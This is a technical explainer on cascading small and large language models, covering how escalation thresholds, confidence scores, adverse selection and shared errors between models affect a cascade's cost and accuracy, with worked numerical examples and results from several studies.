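# How much escalation helps when small and large language models make the same mistakes

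## When can passing a question to a larger model help?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but they cost more and take longer. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and some questions then go to a large model. Here, "small" and "large" mean the cheaper first model and the more expensive second model, whatever their actual sizes. To escalate a question (many papers say "defer") is to replace the small model's answer with the large model's.

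This saves money, but its effect on accuracy is less obvious because the large model also makes mistakes, some of them on the same questions the small model gets wrong.

### The procedure

Engineers used cascades in image recognition long before they used them with language models, and the recipe has hardly changed. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, set it out as a short algorithm. For two models it goes like this:

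1. The small model answers the question.
2. The system computes an escalation score for that answer. Most often this is the small model's confidence.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off that the operator chose beforehand.
4. If the score is high enough, the small model's answer stands and the system keeps the question. If the score is too low, the system escalates the question and returns whatever the large model answers.

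The same method works for three or more models in a row, but the extra stages seem to add little. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tuned cascades from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never raised it by more than 0.43 percentage points.

A confidence score should be higher when the model's answer is more likely to be right. On a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option a probability, and the simplest score is the highest of these. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, used the gap between the top two options. If a model gives four options 46%, 41%, 8% and 5%, the gap is only 5 points, so the question would be among the first to escalate. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, but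 one can ask the model how confident it is instead. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had small models grade students' work and then asked them, "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?", on a scale from 0 to 100. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, list other methods, such as sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Sampling is awkward in a cascade because ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one.

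Operators usually find the threshold by trying many values on questions with known answers. Burleigh tried every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99. A higher threshold sends more questions to the larger model. The score does not have to be an accurate probability. A cascade can still work if the small model is right 70% of the time when its score is 95%, provided that its wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its right ones.

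The usual measure of that ordering is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the small model has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. A small model with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones has 210,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the score orders 168,000 of them correctly. Burleigh measured 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Gemini model reported only three different confidence values across 2,100 decisions, which leaves few useful places to set a threshold. The confidence scores that Bouchard tested had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

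### Why people build cascades

The price gap between models is large. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company in October 2026 charged $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, and ten times as much for Claude Fable 5.1. (A token is a piece of text, about four characters in English.)

Suppose a small-model answer costs C_s, a large-model answer costs C_l, and the cascade escalates a fraction q of the questions. The small model answers every question and the large model also answers the escalated ones, so the average cost per question is C_s + q × C_l. This is cheaper than using the large model for everything if q is below 1 − C_s/C_l. If the large model's price is ten times the small model's and their answers are of similar length, a cascade saves money until it escalates 90% of its questions. The threshold is much lower when the two models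 are similar in size. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen3-4B at 12.8 milliseconds per question and Qwen3-8B at 19.6. At those speeds, a cascade uses less computing time than Qwen3-8B alone only if it escalates fewer than about 35% of its questions.

In Burleigh's best result, the models judged whether students had explained a piece of mathematics well enough, a task from the education provider Khan Academy. Claude Haiku 4.5 went first and passed the doubtful cases, 139 out of 2,100, to Claude Opus 4.6. A thousand decisions cost $1.64 with Haiku alone, $9.49 with Opus alone and about $2.27 with the cascade, which was 76% less than with Opus. The median waiting time fell by 61%. Agreement with human graders, on a scale that corrects for chance, was 0.802 for the cascade and 0.819 for Opus alone, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in Burleigh's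 data. But Haiku alone already scored 0.783, so there was little accuracy to gain.

Bouchard's two-model cascades also beat the best single model available on the same budget, by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points depending on the benchmark and the score. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that FrugalGPT, an early cascade system, cut costs by up to 98%. It also warns that every escalation requires a full run of the large model, so the savings shrink when the small model often fails.

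Haiku and Opus belong to one model family, meaning a group of models from one developer that share an architecture (the design of the network), training data or a parent model. Same-family pairs are common in research on cascades. Hossen and colleagues chose them so that the two models would differ mainly in size. Members of a family may also be related through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, explains that distillation traditionally meant copying the teacher's probabilities over all possible outputs, but now also includes training on text the teacher has written. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. The cheap model in a cascade may therefore have learned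 from the expensive one, which is relevant to whether they make the same mistakes.

### Cascades and routers

A router also divides questions between models, but it picks the model before any answer exists. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) make this distinction in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5's router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026) describes a similar feature for programmers, which rates a task on factors such as how hard a bug is to diagnose.

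A router runs one model per question, while a cascade runs two whenever it escalates. But the cascade can use the first model's answer and confidence to decide whether to escalate. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a cascade can revise its choice of model after seeing a response, which a single-step router cannot do. Many working systems combine the two, and researchers use the terms loosely. Hossen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the term "routing", although in their systems the small model answers every question first. Both designs return one of two possible answers, so the same accounting applies.

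### Four outcomes

Take 1,000 questions, invented for the purpose, and let both models answer all of them. Each question then falls into one of four cells.

| Small model | Large model | Outcome | Questions | Effect of escalating one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | both right | 660 | none |
| wrong | right | rescue | 190 | one more right answer |
| right | wrong | harm | 40 | one fewer right answer |
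| wrong | wrong | shared error | 110 | none |

The small model is right on 660 + 40 = 700 questions, or 70%. The large model is right on 660 + 190 = 850, or 85%.

A question from the first cell might be "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", which both models answer with "Au". A rescue might occur on the question "A shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. Is the final price the same as at the start?" The small model answers yes, and the large model correctly answers no, it is 4% lower.

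Harms, where the small model is right and the large model is wrong, can happen because the large model is better only on average. Asked "Which weighs more, two kilograms of feathers or one kilogram of lead?", the small model might correctly answer "the feathers", while the large model gives the answer to the familiar riddle, that they weigh the same. In a shared error, both models are wrong. Asked "Which planet is closest to Earth, averaged over time?", both might answer Venus, when the right answer is Mercury. It would still count as a shared error if one of them had answered Mars.

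Only two of the cells, rescues and harms, affect the cascade's accuracy. Its score is the small model's 700 right answers, plus one for every rescue it escalates and minus one for every harm it escalates. If the cascade escalates everything, it gets 700 + 190 − 40 = 850, which is the large model's own score. The operator pays for all 1,000 calls to the large model, but 770 of them don't affect accuracy, because both models are right on 660 questions and both are wrong on another 110.

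The accuracies of the two models do not determine the counts in the table. A pair with 150 rescues, no harms and 150 shared errors would also score 70% and 85%, but its large model could correct only half of the small model's mistakes. Measuring what a cascade can gain requires running both models on the same questions and counting the rescues, harms and shared errors.

Wang and colleagues did this for their two Qwen models, on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. The smaller model got 61.8% right and the larger one 68.9%. Rescues made up 12.4% of the questions and harms 5.3%, which accounts for the 7.1-point gap between the models. Both models were therefore wrong on 25.8% of the questions, and the larger one corrected only about a third of the smaller one's mistakes.

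### The trouble with the usual rule

Most cascades escalate a question when the small model is probably wrong. Suppose a score detected the small model's errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and picked out exactly the 300 questions that model gets wrong. The large model would correct 190 of them and get the other 110 wrong at full price. Its error rate would be 15% across all questions but more than a third on the escalated ones, an effect Zellinger and Thomson call adverse selection. If the budget covered only 190 calls, accuracy would also suffer. A score that detects only the small model's errors can't separate the questions the large model would correct from those both models get wrong, so 190 calls spread at random over the 300 questions would correct about 120 and waste the other 70.

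Escalating a question changes the chance of a correct answer by the large model's chance of being right minus the small model's. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that escalating the least certain answers first is the best possible policy whenever it puts questions in the same order as that difference. This is true, for example, when the large model has the same chance of error on every question, however high that chance is. Wang and colleagues write that the rule is correct only when the large model never errs, which is a stricter condition than necessary.

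Escalating the questions the small model is most likely to get wrong can be the wrong order when the large model also struggles with them. Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of answering one question correctly and the large model has a 90% chance, while on a second question their chances are 20% and 30%. Escalating the first question raises the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, and escalating the second raises it by only 10, but a rule based only on the small model's chances would escalate the second question first. If the large model's accuracy falls more slowly than the small model's as questions get harder, the order is still right, but each escalation helps less than it would if the two models made mistakes on different questions.

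Hossen and colleagues measured how often the small model was less confident on a question that the large model would correct than on a question that escalation would not improve. This AUROC, for rescues instead of errors, averaged 0.705 on a topic-classification benchmark and 0.612 on reading comprehension. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning it was 0.510, close to chance, and escalating questions based on confidence gave no consistent improvement over escalating them at random. On that test, the small models often held wrong answers with high confidence, and even the large models got fewer than 30% of the questions right. All of these models were tiny by current standards, with one to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the exact values may not carry over to the models companies sell today.

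## How often is the large model wrong on the questions it is sent?

A perfect score would flag exactly the small model's 300 mistakes, but real scores also flag many correct answers and miss some mistakes. Suppose the operator in the running example chooses a threshold that escalates 400 of the 1,000 questions. The small model answered 220 of these wrong and 180 right. The large model answers 90 of the 220 wrong and 20 of the 180 wrong.

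| | Escalated | Kept | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 160 | 500 | 660 |
| Rescue | 130 | 60 | 190 |
| Harm | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Shared error | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Small model wrong | 220 (55%) | 80 (13.3%) | 300 (30%) |
| Large model wrong | 110 (27.5%) | 40 (6.7%) | 150 (15%) |

The large model gets 110 of the 400 escalated questions wrong. Its error rate on these questions, called its conditional error rate, is therefore 27.5%, compared with 15% on all 1,000 questions. An operator who relied on the 15% figure would expect only 60 mistakes among the escalated questions.

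### Adverse selection

The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are also the most eager to buy a policy. A cascade has a similar problem because questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others.

Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, tested three Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, they used only the smallest model's confidence to predict whether each model would be right. All three models were less accurate when that confidence was lower, although the larger ones lost less accuracy. Compared with a random split of the questions, escalation therefore means that the small model makes fewer mistakes on the questions it keeps, but the large model makes more on those it receives. The cascade beats the random split only if the small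 model loses more accuracy on difficult questions than the large model does.

The overlap between the two models' mistakes explains only part of the rise from 15% to 27.5%. Across the full set, the large model misses 37% of the questions that the small model gets wrong and 6% of those it gets right. The small model's mistakes make up 30% of the full set but 55% of the escalated questions. If the score only concentrated those mistakes, the large model would miss about 91 of the 400 escalated questions, or 23%. It misses 19 more than that because low confidence also marks the harder questions within each group. Among the small model's mistakes, the large model misses 41% of the escalated questions and 25% of the kept ones. So a pair's counts of rescues, harms and shared errors do not determine the conditional error rate, which also depends on which questions the score selects.

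### The covariance identity

A short formula connects these quantities to the accuracy of the whole cascade. For each question, let D be 1 if the cascade escalates it and 0 if not. Let S be 1 if the small model is wrong, and L be 1 if the large model is wrong. The cascade gives a wrong answer when it keeps a question that the small model gets wrong or escalates one that the large model gets wrong. Its error rate is therefore the average, over all questions, of

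(1 − D) × S + D × L

Write q for the fraction of questions escalated, as before, and e_s and e_l for the two models' overall error rates. The average of D × L is the share of questions that the cascade escalates and the large model then gets wrong. If escalation had nothing to do with the large model's mistakes, that share would be q × e_l. The difference between the actual share and this one is the covariance of D and L:

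Cov(D, L) = average of D × L − q × e_l

The covariance of D and S has the same form. Substituting both into the average gives

cascade error = (1 − q) × e_s + q × e_l + Cov(D, L) − Cov(D, S)

Zellinger and Thomson stated this result without proof in 2024 and proved it in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). The first two terms are the error rate of a cascade that escalates the same number of questions at random, and the last two are the effect of choosing those questions by a score.

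In the running example, escalating 400 questions at random would give an error rate of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24%. The cascade escalates 220 of the small model's mistakes, which is 22% of all questions, compared with 12% under random escalation, so Cov(D, S) is 10 points. Escalated questions that the large model gets wrong make up 11% of all questions, compared with 6% under random escalation, so Cov(D, L) is 5 points. The cascade's error rate is therefore 24% + 5% − 10% = 19%, and its accuracy is 81%.

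Counting the mistakes gives the same answer. The small model is wrong on 80 of the questions it keeps and the large model is wrong on 110 of the escalated ones, so the cascade makes 190 mistakes in 1,000 questions. Equivalently, the small model alone gets 700 questions right, and escalation adds 130 rescues and subtracts 20 harms, which gives 810.

The large model's error rate on escalated questions can also be calculated from the covariance, as e_l + Cov(D, L)/q = 15% + 5%/0.4 = 27.5%. A given covariance raises this rate more when a smaller fraction of questions is escalated.

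### Is the large model's term negligible?

Zellinger and Thomson write that Cov(D, L) is much smaller than Cov(D, S) in practice. They therefore treat Cov(D, S) alone as a strong indicator of how well a cascade works. They call it the "cascade error reduction" and use it to compare first-stage models. In the running example, the cascade error reduction is 10 points, twice the cascade's actual improvement over a random split.

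Whether the remark holds depends partly on how good the large model is. Cov(D, L) cannot exceed (1 − q) × e_l, the value it reaches when all of the large model's mistakes fall on escalated questions. If the large model errs on 2% of questions and the cascade escalates 40%, the covariance is at most 1.2 percentage points. Zellinger and Thomson's experiments used Qwen3 235B as the large model, one of a group of reasoning models that made far fewer mistakes on hard mathematics questions than the small models. With a large model like that, ignoring the covariance may do little harm.

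*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a test with less accurate models. The models judged how well a text met a written criterion, and human ratings supplied the right answers. The first stage was Jev, a very cheap classifier that returns only probabilities over a fixed list of verdicts. Doubtful verdicts went to a general language model, GPT-5.6 Luna for the LFQA set and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the others. For each set of texts, the paper reports both models' accuracy on the kept and the escalated verdicts. These figures are enough to calculate both covariances, because each equals q × (1 − q) times the gap between a model's error rates on the escalated and the kept verdicts.

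| Texts graded | Share escalated | Large model wrong, kept | Large model wrong, escalated | Cov(D, S), points | Cov(D, L), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 12% | 21.9% | 38.4% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Health advice from chatbots (HealthBench) | 33% | 16.7% | 27.9% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Turns in a dialogue (FED-Turn) | 49% | 23.9% | 46.3% | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 45% | 45.1% | 46.5% | 4.1 | 0.3 |
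| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 52% | 14.6% | 41.2% | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Replies in factual chat (USR-TC) | 59% | 20.4% | 35.7% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Replies in personal chat (USR-PC) | 28% | 25.7% | 24.7% | 4.3 | −0.2 |

In five of the seven sets, the large model's covariance is between 42% and 78% of the small model's, so it cancels a large part of the benefit of choosing questions by confidence. It is close to zero in the other two, HelpSteer2 and USR-PC. The HelpSteer2 result deserves little weight, because always giving the same ratings, whatever the text, is right 60% of the time on that set, more often than Gemini. USR-PC is a more convincing exception. Gemini did about as well there on the verdicts that Jev was unsure of as on the rest. Two further sets can't be compared, because the most accurate threshold left Jev with only one or two verdicts.

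The models in these cascades have fairly similar accuracy, and on RiceChem Jev is the better of the two. A much stronger large model would lower the maximum possible covariance. But the covariance is clearly not negligible in general, and the only way to know its size for a particular pair is to measure it.

### How the rate changes with the threshold

A low threshold sends the large model only the questions on which the small model is least confident, which are usually the hardest. As the threshold rises, the large model also receives easier questions, and its conditional error rate approaches its overall error rate. In the running example, it reaches the overall rate of 15% when the cascade escalates all 1,000 questions.

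For HelpSteer2, Rao and Callison-Burch give results at two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.50. Together these divide the 352 verdicts into three groups.

| Jev's confidence | Verdicts | Jev right | Gemini right | Gemini's error rate | Net gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 51 | 7 | 22 | 57% | +15 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 108 | 56 | 63 | 42% | +7 |
| 0.50 or above | 193 | 108 | 106 | 45% | −2 |

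Gemini is wrong on 57% of the verdicts it receives at the lower threshold, 47% at the higher one, and 46% if it receives everything. Yet the first 51 escalations add 15 right answers, the next 108 add 7, and the last 193 lose 2. Gemini did badly on the first group, but Jev did far worse, so a high error rate on escalated verdicts doesn't prove that a cascade is escalating too much. The groups are small and the caution about HelpSteer2's labels still applies, but the arithmetic would be the same for any pair of models.

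The best escalation rate also varies from task to task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports on a three-stage cascade for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. The most accurate model went first, so the others could help only where it was weak. For three of the five types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first model escalated 20–30% of the items, and accuracy eventually fell at higher rates. For a fourth type, any escalation made the cascade worse.

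### Measuring the rate

To find the conditional error rate, an operator needs the large model's answers to a set of escalated questions and a way to mark them. A working cascade already logs these answers, so they are easy to get. People usually do the marking. Another language model can do it more cheaply, but it may share the mistakes of the models it marks.

The large model never runs on the kept questions, so the logs don't show which of them it would get wrong. The operator therefore cannot calculate the covariance or the large model's error rate across all the questions. A published benchmark score is a poor substitute, because real users ask different questions. The logs are enough to evaluate a lower threshold, which would escalate only some of the questions already escalated, but not a higher one.

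The operator can fix this by also sending a random sample of the kept questions to the large model in the background, while users still receive the small model's answers. Suppose the operator does this for 150 of the 600 kept questions, and the large model misses 10 of them, or 6.7%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all questions gives an estimated overall error rate for the large model of 0.4 × 27.5% + 0.6 × 6.7% = 15%. Pooling the 400 escalated questions with the 150 sampled ones would instead give 120 mistakes in 550, or 22%, which is much too high because escalated questions are over-represented. The sample has to be random because checking only the least confident of the kept questions would reintroduce adverse selection.

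Whether the cascade is better than the large model alone also depends on the kept questions, because the two give identical answers on escalated ones. Rao and Callison-Burch write that the cascade's accuracy minus the large model's equals the share of questions kept times the small model's lead over the large model on those questions. In the running example, the small model is right on 520 of the 600 kept questions (86.7%) and the large model would be right on 560 (93.3%). The cascade therefore scores 0.6 × 6.7 ≈ 4 points less than the large model, or 81% against 85%.

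All of these numbers are estimates from samples. For a rate r measured on n questions, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r)/n) on either side of r. With 110 mistakes in 400 questions, this margin is about 4.4 points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 23% and 32%. That is well above 15%, but the size of the problem is still quite uncertain. At the same error rate, the margin would be almost 9 points with 100 escalated questions, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,900. Collecting enough questions takes longer when the cascade escalates few of them. At an escalation rate of 7%, it has to handle about 5,700 questions to produce 400 escalations.

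Comparisons between models are more precise when both answer the same questions. The 4-point gap between the cascade and the large model has a margin of error of about 1.7 points if the operator compares their answers question by question. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin would be 3.3 points, almost as large as the gap.

Choosing the threshold can also bias the result, because an operator who tries many thresholds and reports the best one on the same data is partly reporting luck. To check this, Rao and Callison-Burch chose thresholds and models on a random half of the data, scored them on the other half, and repeated the process 50 times. Jev's cascade on HelpSteer2 had beaten the best single model by 0.6 points with the best threshold in hindsight, but it fell 0.9 points short on held-out data. Zellinger and Thomson avoided the problem in *Economic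 Evaluation of LLMs* by tuning each threshold on 250 questions and testing it on another 250.

### Estimating it from a few hundred examples

Marked examples are expensive, and in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson try to get more out of a small number. Instead of counting mistakes above and below each possible threshold, they fit a statistical description of how the two models' confidence varies together. They used about 300 training examples for each of six benchmarks. For two models, the method has four steps:

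1. For each model, fit a curve that converts its raw confidence into an estimated probability of being right.
2. Describe how often each value of that probability occurs. Some models need an extra spike at the top of the scale: GPT-4o mini reported complete certainty on 45.7% of MMLU questions.
3. Join the two distributions with a copula, a function that specifies how strongly high or low values of one quantity go with high or low values of another.
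4. Average the large model's estimated probability of being right over the questions on which the small model falls below the threshold. One minus that average is the predicted conditional error rate.

For longer cascades, Zellinger and Thomson assume that each model's confidence depends only on the previous model's confidence. This is a Markov property, so their statistical model is a Markov-copula model.

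The Gumbel copula they chose has a single parameter, derived from Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two models agree when each ranks questions by its confidence. Kendall's τ is the share of all question pairs that the two models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had a τ of 0.55 in one of Zellinger and Thomson's comparisons. If a cascade escalated the 40% of questions on which GPT-4o mini was least confident, the Gumbel copula implies that about 72% of those questions would also be among the 40% on which GPT-4o was least confident. If the two models' confidence were unrelated, the figure would be 40%.

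In the same comparison, τ was 0.58 within the Llama family, between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. Across families, it was 0.54 between GPT-4o and the largest Llama, and 0.46 between that Llama and Qwen2.5 72B. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that models from the same family are more closely correlated, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.54 is tiny. Size also seems to matter, since on MMLU the correlation with the largest Llama rose from 0.21 for the 1-billion model to 0.57 for the 70-billion one. All these figures measure correlation in confidence rather than in mistakes, and two models can be unsure about the same questions but get different ones wrong.

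The copula fitted the Llama models well. On held-out questions, a statistical test rejected it in 1 of 60 combinations of model pair and benchmark. For OpenAI and Qwen models, the test rejected it in 8 of 36, though the discrepancies were small. With 30 or fewer training examples, thresholds chosen this way gave a 10.2% smaller area under the curve of errors against cost than a standard search method did. The first step is probably the weak point for anyone who wants the conditional error rate itself. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, the models' estimated probabilities of being right were off by an average of 7.4 points, more than the sampling margin from marking 400 escalated questions.

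### Same-family models in educational scoring

Burleigh had both models in each pair score every decision, including those the cascade would leave to the small model, so the two can be compared on both sides of the threshold. The 2,100 decisions came from 1,200 conversations between students and a chatbot about four high-school mathematics problems. Three experts independently judged whether each student had met a criterion, and the majority view counted as correct. The large models never saw the small models' answers. For each pair, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept the cascade's agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold did this for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest agreement.

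Burleigh's chance-corrected scale was Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because 75% of the correct verdicts were "not met", so a program that always gave that verdict would have an accuracy of 75% but a kappa of zero.

| Small and large model | Escalated | Large model, all decisions | Small model, escalated | Large model, escalated |
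|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 990 (47%) | 0.770 | 0.502 | 0.669 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 (7%) | 0.819 | 0.211 | 0.471 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 263 (13%) | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.513 |

On the escalated decisions, each large model agreed with the experts more than its small relative did, by 0.17 to 0.26. The large models could therefore correct mistakes despite belonging to the same family. But each agreed with the experts less on those decisions than it did overall, as adverse selection would predict. Agreement was 0.10 lower for GPT-5.4, which received almost half of the decisions, and 0.35 lower for Claude Opus 4.6, which received only the least certain 7%.

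The models in each pair differed in reasoning as well as size. Burleigh let the large models reason at length before answering and switched that feature off for the small ones, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. Kappa also depends on how many verdicts of each kind a group contains, so a fall in kappa does not convert directly into a rise in the error rate.

Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements about the right answer. The experts split two to one on 213 decisions, and all three small models were less confident on those than on the unanimous ones. Escalation therefore sends the large model more of the decisions with the least reliable labels. When the large model gives the same answer as the outvoted expert, that answer counts as an error.

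Neither the GPT cascade nor the Claude cascade performed detectably worse than its large model. The Gemini cascade did, by 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.042). This gap came from the 1,837 decisions that the cascade did not escalate. Flash-Lite's confidence was nearly constant, so too many of its mistakes remained among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's weaker performance on the 263 escalated decisions cannot explain the gap, because the cascade gave the same answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro on all of them.

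## How much accuracy do shared errors cost?

The cascade in the running example gets 81% of the questions right. That is 5 points below what an operator would forecast from the large model's overall accuracy, 8 points below the best score possible from choosing between the two models' answers, and 4 points below the large model alone. Shared errors affect each gap differently.

### The forecast from overall accuracy

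Suppose the operator knows that the small model is right on 520 of the 600 kept questions, and that the large model scores 85% overall. The obvious forecast is 520 + 0.85 × 400 = 860 right answers, or 86%. But the large model is right on only 290 of the 400 escalated questions, so the cascade gets 810. The missing 5 points are the lost gain. This is the accuracy a cascade would have had if the large model erred on escalated questions only at its overall rate, minus the accuracy it has:

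lost gain = q × (conditional error rate − e_l) = 0.4 × (27.5% − 15%) = 5 points

The accuracy lost to shared errors equals Cov(D, L), the large model's term in the covariance identity. The forecast has the right number of mistakes for the large model but is wrong about which inputs it gets wrong.

About 3.1 of the 5 points come from the overlap between the two models' mistakes, and the other 1.9 come from the link between low confidence and harder questions within each group. The lost gain therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the models, and it is zero if the cascade escalates every question or none.

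An error of this size can reverse a decision. The forecast of 86% is higher than the large model's 85%, so the operator would expect the cascade to be more accurate than the large model while calling it 60% less often. The cascade does save those calls, but it is 4 points less accurate than the large model.

### The ceiling

At least one of the two models is right on 660 + 190 + 40 = 890 questions, so 89% is the accuracy ceiling for any rule that chooses between their answers. Both answers are wrong on the other 110 questions. (A system that wrote a new answer after reading both could in principle exceed the ceiling.) To reach the ceiling, a cascade has to escalate all 190 rescues and none of the 40 harms, which it would do if its score flagged exactly the small model's 300 mistakes.

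If the two models' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 30% × 15% = 4.5% of the questions, and the ceiling would be 95.5%. The overlap in their mistakes lowers the ceiling by 6.5 points. The effect was larger for the two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues tested. That pair's ceiling would have been about 88% with independent mistakes, but it was 74.2%.

### Why overlap does not affect escalating everything

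The large model's right answers are the questions both models get right plus the rescues. The small model's are the questions both get right plus the harms. Subtracting one from the other gives

rescues − harms = large model's right answers − small model's right answers

In the running example, 190 − 40 = 850 − 700 = 150. The two accuracies determine this difference, however much the mistakes overlap. All four pairs in this table score 70% and 85%.

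| Shared errors | Both right | Rescues | Harms | Accuracy if everything is escalated | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 300 | 150 | 85% | 100% |
| 45 (independent mistakes) | 595 | 255 | 105 | 85% | 95.5% |
| 110 (running example) | 660 | 190 | 40 | 85% | 89% |
| 150 (the most possible) | 700 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 85% |

Each additional shared error removes one rescue and one harm. These effects cancel out if the cascade escalates every question, and they cancel out on average if it escalates questions at random. Overlap matters only when the cascade selects which questions to escalate, because the aim of selection is to escalate the rescues without the harms.

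The ceiling is also the large model's accuracy plus the share of harms, here 85% + 4% = 89%. A cascade can do better than the large model only on harms. With no harms, as in the last row, a cascade can at best match the large model, and only if it escalates every rescue.

### Why independence is a generous standard

The two models' mistakes are independent only if the large model is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not the small model does. Hardly any pair of useful models could meet this condition, because some questions are harder than others for all models.

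Suppose that half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The small model misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the large model misses 2% and 28%, so their overall error rates are still 30% and 15%. If the mistakes are independent within each half, we would expect 500 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 1 shared error on the easy questions and 500 × 0.50 × 0.28 = 70 on the hard ones. That makes about 71, compared with 45 if the mistakes were independent across all 1,000 questions. A sharper division would produce more shared errors. If the small model missed 70% of 400 hard questions and the large model missed 36% of them, and both got nearly all of the other 600 right, the same overall error rates would give about 101.

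In general, let s(x) and l(x) be the two models' chances of missing question x. If the models err independently on each individual question, the expected rate of shared errors is

e_s × e_l + Cov(s(x), l(x))

The covariance is positive whenever both models' chances of error rise with difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits this insight to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that even independently developed versions of a program tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. The same happens when AI agents write the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two versions failed together on 429 test inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

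Accounting for question difficulty can greatly reduce the measured correlation between models' results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analysed 72 language models' answers to questions on 57 subjects. When the statistical model treated all questions as equally hard, the language models' results looked strongly correlated. When it allowed difficulty to vary, the excess correlation shrank a lot, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) estimates a question's difficulty from how often other models miss it. It gives more weight to shared errors on easy questions because they are better evidence that two models have the same blind spot.

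Longer cascades also help less when the same questions are hard for all the models. Bouchard simulated escalation scores with an AUROC of 0.9 and found that adding a third model improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks. The improvement disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected how hard each question was for all the models.

The cascade's ceiling is 89% whatever the cause of the overlap. Choosing a different pair of models with the same accuracies probably couldn't close the whole 6.5-point gap between 89% and 95.5%.

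### Beating the large model

The cascade can differ from the large model only on the kept questions. On 20 of these, only the small model is right (harms), and on 60, only the large model would have been right (rescues). The cascade therefore answers 40 fewer questions correctly than the large model. It would be more accurate than the large model only if it kept more harms than rescues.

The 20 shared errors among the kept questions do not lower the cascade's accuracy relative to the large model's, because the large model would also have got them wrong. Overlap therefore makes it safer to keep the small model's answer, which helps a cascade save money, but it also leaves fewer questions on which the cascade can beat the large model.

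Rao and Callison-Burch found both effects in their study of automatic graders. They had some reason to expect little overlap, because TypeSafe's classifier, Jev, writes no text, while general language models reason before they answer. TypeSafe calls Jev a decision model. They compared Jev and a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, with three fairly cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The pairs came from nine sets of texts, or panels, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. Two panels have yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly use rating scales.

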